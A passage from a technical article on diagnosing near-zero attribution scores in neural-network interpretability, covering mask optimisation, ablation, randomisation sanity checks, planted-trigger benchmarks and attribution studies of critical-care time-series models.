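Agreement between different methods is weaker evidence. Somani and Prasad's *Rethinking Explainer Trust* treats it as a sign of stability, not correctness. In its tests on one set of photographs, the regions highlighted by Grad-CAM and LIME often overlapped by less than 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match. Methods that sample the same flat region can also agree because they fail in the same way. In the two-feature classifier, the plain gradient, gradient times input and IG from (0.8, 0.8) all give both features equal scores near zero.

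### What moved the mask

For an optimised mask, the developer can record how far each entry moved and split its gradient into the part from the model's output (the data term) and the part from the penalties. If the data term is far smaller than the penalty part in the early steps, the penalties are mainly determining how the mask changes. This comparison is less useful at the end of optimisation, because the two parts balance at a good solution. Adam rescales gradients, so they need to be recorded before that step.

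It helps to repeat the search twice, once from different starting values and once without the data term. If the search without the data term ends at the same mask, the model had no visible effect on the scores. That still doesn't prove the features matter, since a mask of zeros can be correct, as it is for the two-feature classifier with fill value 0.8.

If the ranking changes with the mask's starting values, the model's gradients may be flat, or several features may be interchangeable. If the mask hardly changes during optimization, the gradients may be flat, or the mask may have started close to the best solution.

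### Single and joint ablation

Ablating a feature by replacing its value tests directly whether its near-zero score is a false negative. The developer should record the resulting change in both probability and log-odds. The replacement value should come from an input for which the model gives a different output, or the ablated input will stay in the flat region.

Ablating one feature at a time misses redundant features, as in the capped sum, where either feature alone keeps the output at 1. Testing all pairs is rarely possible, since an image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels. A faster test replaces all the features with near-zero scores at once and leaves the rest unchanged. If the output changes a lot, the group matters, though the effect may come from one feature, from a combination, or from thousands of tiny contributions. Repeatedly halving the group and testing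 each half can narrow this down.

### The checks on the two-feature classifier

The next table shows the results of the checks on the input (1, 1), first with 0.8 as both the baseline and the fill value, then with 0. The mask entries start at 0.3 and 0.7, and plain gradient descent adjusts them for 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 to maximise the probability, without penalties.

| Check | Value 0.8 | Value 0 | Does 0.8 look suspicious? |
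|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled IG heatmap | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | No |
| Raw IG scores | 0.000003 each | 0.5 each | Yes |
| Change in output D | 0.000006 | 1 | Yes |
| Gap between S and D, with enough steps | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | No |
| Largest gradient per feature on the path | 0.0001 | 5 | Yes |
| IG scores for the log-odds | 4 each | 20 each | Yes |
| Final mask | 0.30002 and 0.70002 | 0.8 and 1 | Yes |
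| Data term at the start, beside a size penalty of 0.1 | 0.00000045 | 5 | Yes |
| Drop in probability when x1 is replaced | 0.0000001 | 0.5 | No |
| Drop in probability when both are replaced | 0.000006 | 1 | No |

With a baseline of 0.8, the heatmap looks normal, the scores add up to the change in output, and more steps would not change them. Setting the features to 0.8 also seems to confirm that they are unimportant. The raw scores, the change in output and the gradient all indicate a flat path, and the log-odds scores show that the sigmoid causes the flatness. Ablation to 0 shows that the features do matter, since setting either one to 0 halves the probability and setting both to 0 removes it.

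The mask with fill value 0 also ends with the same ranking it started with. One step takes x1 to 0.8 and x2 to 1, where the probability is close to 1, so the search stops. How far the mask moved is therefore a better sign of flatness here than whether the ranking depends on the start.

### From symptom to next test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| All scores tiny, output level along the path | Baseline in the same flat region, or no influence | Run the model on other baselines, then ablate to one that changes the output |
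| Scores tiny for the probability, large for the log-odds | Flat softmax or sigmoid | Use the log-odds and confirm by ablation |
| Scores exactly zero for every feature | Rounding, inactive units or a step function | Repeat in 64-bit arithmetic with the log-odds, then ablate |
| Large D, but S near zero | Missed jump or step function | Run the model halfway between the two points where the output changes |
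| D near zero, large scores of opposite sign | Cancellation, or noise from directions off the path | Ablate single features and compare the signs |
| Total near zero for one word or pixel | Cancellation between its numbers or channels | Inspect the parts before adding them up |
| Mask stays at its starting values | Flat model at the masked inputs, or a good start | Run the model on the fully masked input, then change the fill value |
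| Mask matches a search without the data term | Penalties decided the scores | Lower the penalties and change the loss or fill value |
| Mask ranking changes with the start | Flat model or interchangeable features | Compare the data terms, then ablate jointly |
| No effect from single ablation, large effect from joint ablation | Redundant features | Ablate smaller groups |
| No effect from single or joint ablation with several realistic values | Probably no influence on this prediction | Test other inputs before dropping the feature from the model |

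Zhang and Wang's reliability score can flag some bad estimates for components inside a language model. When the estimate is zero, they recommend limits on the absolute error instead. Cases of attention self-repair still require joint patching.

### Tests with planted answers

A test with a known answer can show that an attribution method is wrong. The answer is known for Hao's handmade networks and for the image classifiers in which Yang and colleagues planted trigger patterns. The triggers worked on up to 100% of images, so a near-zero score for the whole trigger would be a clear false negative.

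Restoring pixels to their clean values, instead of blacking them out, keeps the altered image close to real data. The test also measures both whether the attacker's class loses support and whether the true class regains it. A method that only found pixels that confuse the network could do well on the first measure without explaining the prediction. All nine methods were better at reducing support for the attacker's class than at restoring support for the true one.

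The methods were no better at finding more visible triggers. Yang and colleagues suggest that a network can learn an obvious trigger without finely adjusting its weights. Saturation could also produce this pattern, because a strong trigger may push the output into a flat region, but they did not test that explanation.

Success on a planted trigger is weaker evidence than failure. It shows that the method can find one feature that training made unusually decisive. The method may still miss the evidence for an ordinary prediction, which may be spread over many pixels.

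### Randomised models

Another control checks whether the scores depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two versions. One replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The other trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

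When the weights became random, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as they should. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, so they could not help debug the trained network. IG and gradient times input maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had random weights, because both methods multiply the gradient by the input. But their signed pixel rankings lost all correlation with the original rankings almost as soon as the top layers changed.

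The test isn't designed to detect flat gradients. Adebayo and colleagues rescale each map to between −1 and 1, which removes the magnitude of its scores. Suppose random weights turn the two-feature classifier into sigmoid(3x1 − 2x2 − 1). At (1, 1), its gradient is (0.75, −0.5), which rescales to (1, −0.67). The trained classifier's rescaled map is (1, 1). Because the maps differ, the plain gradient passes, even though its scores for the trained model are only 0.00000004. Pure noise would also pass, since the noise would differ from one network to the next.

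Later work also questions what failing the randomisation test means. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) combined several objects in one image and trained networks to classify only one of them, so the relevant object was known. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed the test on these images, so the result depends on the data as well as the method. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the result also depends on how the tester draws the random weights, and that random weights may make the gradients noisier. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only to complement others because of its known shortcomings.

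An attribution map that stays the same when the model's weights are randomized is insensitive to those weights in the tested setting. A change in the map shows that it depends on the weights in some way, but the map may still be an incorrect explanation.

### Attribution in critical care

An empty attribution map is hard to diagnose without a known answer, as time-series models in intensive care show. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) applied 14 attribution methods to a model that predicts every five minutes whether a patient's circulation will fail within 12 hours. Each patient's record had 231 measurements at 2,016 time steps.

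Yadav and Subbian compared the maps for two consecutive predictions in each of two patients. IG, DeepLIFT and related methods gave the current time step the highest scores and the earlier steps almost no attribution. These maps also changed sharply within five minutes. Ablating one value at a time produced maps that looked like random noise. The mask methods Dynamask and ExtrMask produced smoother maps, with scores that rose as the failure approached. Yadav and Subbian conclude that mask methods are more reliable for such tasks.

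The empty maps are consistent with flat gradients, but also with two other explanations. The model may rely mainly on the latest measurements, which would make the low scores correct. Replacing all earlier measurements at once, while keeping the latest ones, would help to test this. The colour scale may also hide moderate scores for earlier measurements next to very high scores for the latest ones. Checking the raw scores would test that.

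The choice of time steps is also a problem. The task requires predictions only while the patient is not yet in circulatory failure, but both predictions explained for each patient were made during a failure. The maps may therefore show little about how the model predicts failure in advance.

The smoothness of the masks is also weak evidence, because Dynamask's loss rewards smooth masks whatever the model does. A search without the data term would show how much of the smoothness comes from the penalty. The rise before failure is more interesting, but it comes from only two patients, and nobody knows which measurements the model used.

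In one of their observations, the correct scores are known. Some ablation maps gave nonzero scores to measurements taken after the prediction. Yadav and Subbian had built the model so that it could not use later data, so these scores should be exactly zero. Either the model was not as strictly limited to the past as they intended, or the scores contained an error. Scoring measurements that the model should not be able to use is an easy control for any time-series model.

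Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite about masks in a larger comparison, *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*. They tested attribution methods on five models and two hospital datasets with 28,626 and 46,140 intensive-care stays. The models predicted death, readmission and long stays from the first 48 hours of data. The table shows the average change in prediction as the highest-scoring events were replaced, so higher is better.

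| Model | IG | Dynamask | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete transformer | 0.060 | 0.019 | 0.002 |
| The same, with pretraining | 0.051 | 0.032 | 0.003 |
| HyMaTE | 0.049 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| BAT | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.006 |
| STraTS | 0.067 | 0.034 | 0.007 |

IG beat Dynamask on all five models. Dynamask still beat random scores, so its masks contained some information about the models. But at identifying measurements that doctors would consider severe, Dynamask's values were only 0.49 to 0.51, where 0.5 is chance, while IG's were 0.55 to 0.60. That comparison shows whether the scores match medical judgement, which may differ from what the model uses.

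These results contradict a general claim that masks are more reliable in critical care. They don't show whether masks are more reliable for Yadav and Subbian's task, which has dense data and a new prediction every five minutes. Yeo and colleagues used sparse, irregular records, and they note that most attribution methods for time series need ad hoc changes to handle such data. That may have put Dynamask at a disadvantage.

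### Where ablation is unreliable

Yeo and colleagues' comparison, like most tests of attribution, uses ablation as its reference. But a change after ablation can have several causes, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that their empirical tests could not separate three of them: unnatural inputs, a badly behaved model and a bad attribution method. A large drop in output may mean that the feature mattered, or only that the network was never trained on inputs with that feature removed.

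The size of the effect also depends on what replaces the original values. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) scored attribution methods by ablation with six kinds of replacement. On one dataset, IG scored 0.075 for a ResNet when the replacement was zeros, but only 0.008 for the same ResNet when it was uniform noise.

Realistic replacements reduce the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but they can preserve the information the original value carried. Yeo and colleagues mainly replaced each event with the same patient's nearest value of the same measurement. If a patient's blood pressure has been low for hours, this swaps one low value for another, and the prediction may hardly change even if low blood pressure decided it. They also tested deleting the event and, separately, replacing it with the typical value in the training data, which measure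 different things.

Redundancy probably also explains some of the noise in Yadav and Subbian's ablation maps, because a single five-minute reading seldom adds much information that its neighbours lack. Replacing a measurement for a whole hour would remove more of the information and need 38,808 runs instead of 465,696. Longer blocks need even fewer runs but blur the timing.

Ablation therefore shows how this model's output responds to this replacement. A zero result applies only to the values, groups and output that the developer tested. Sarpong and Commey recommend that studies report such choices, including the reference, path and perturbation method, along with the scores. For a near-zero score, studies should also report its raw size and the change in output between baseline and input.
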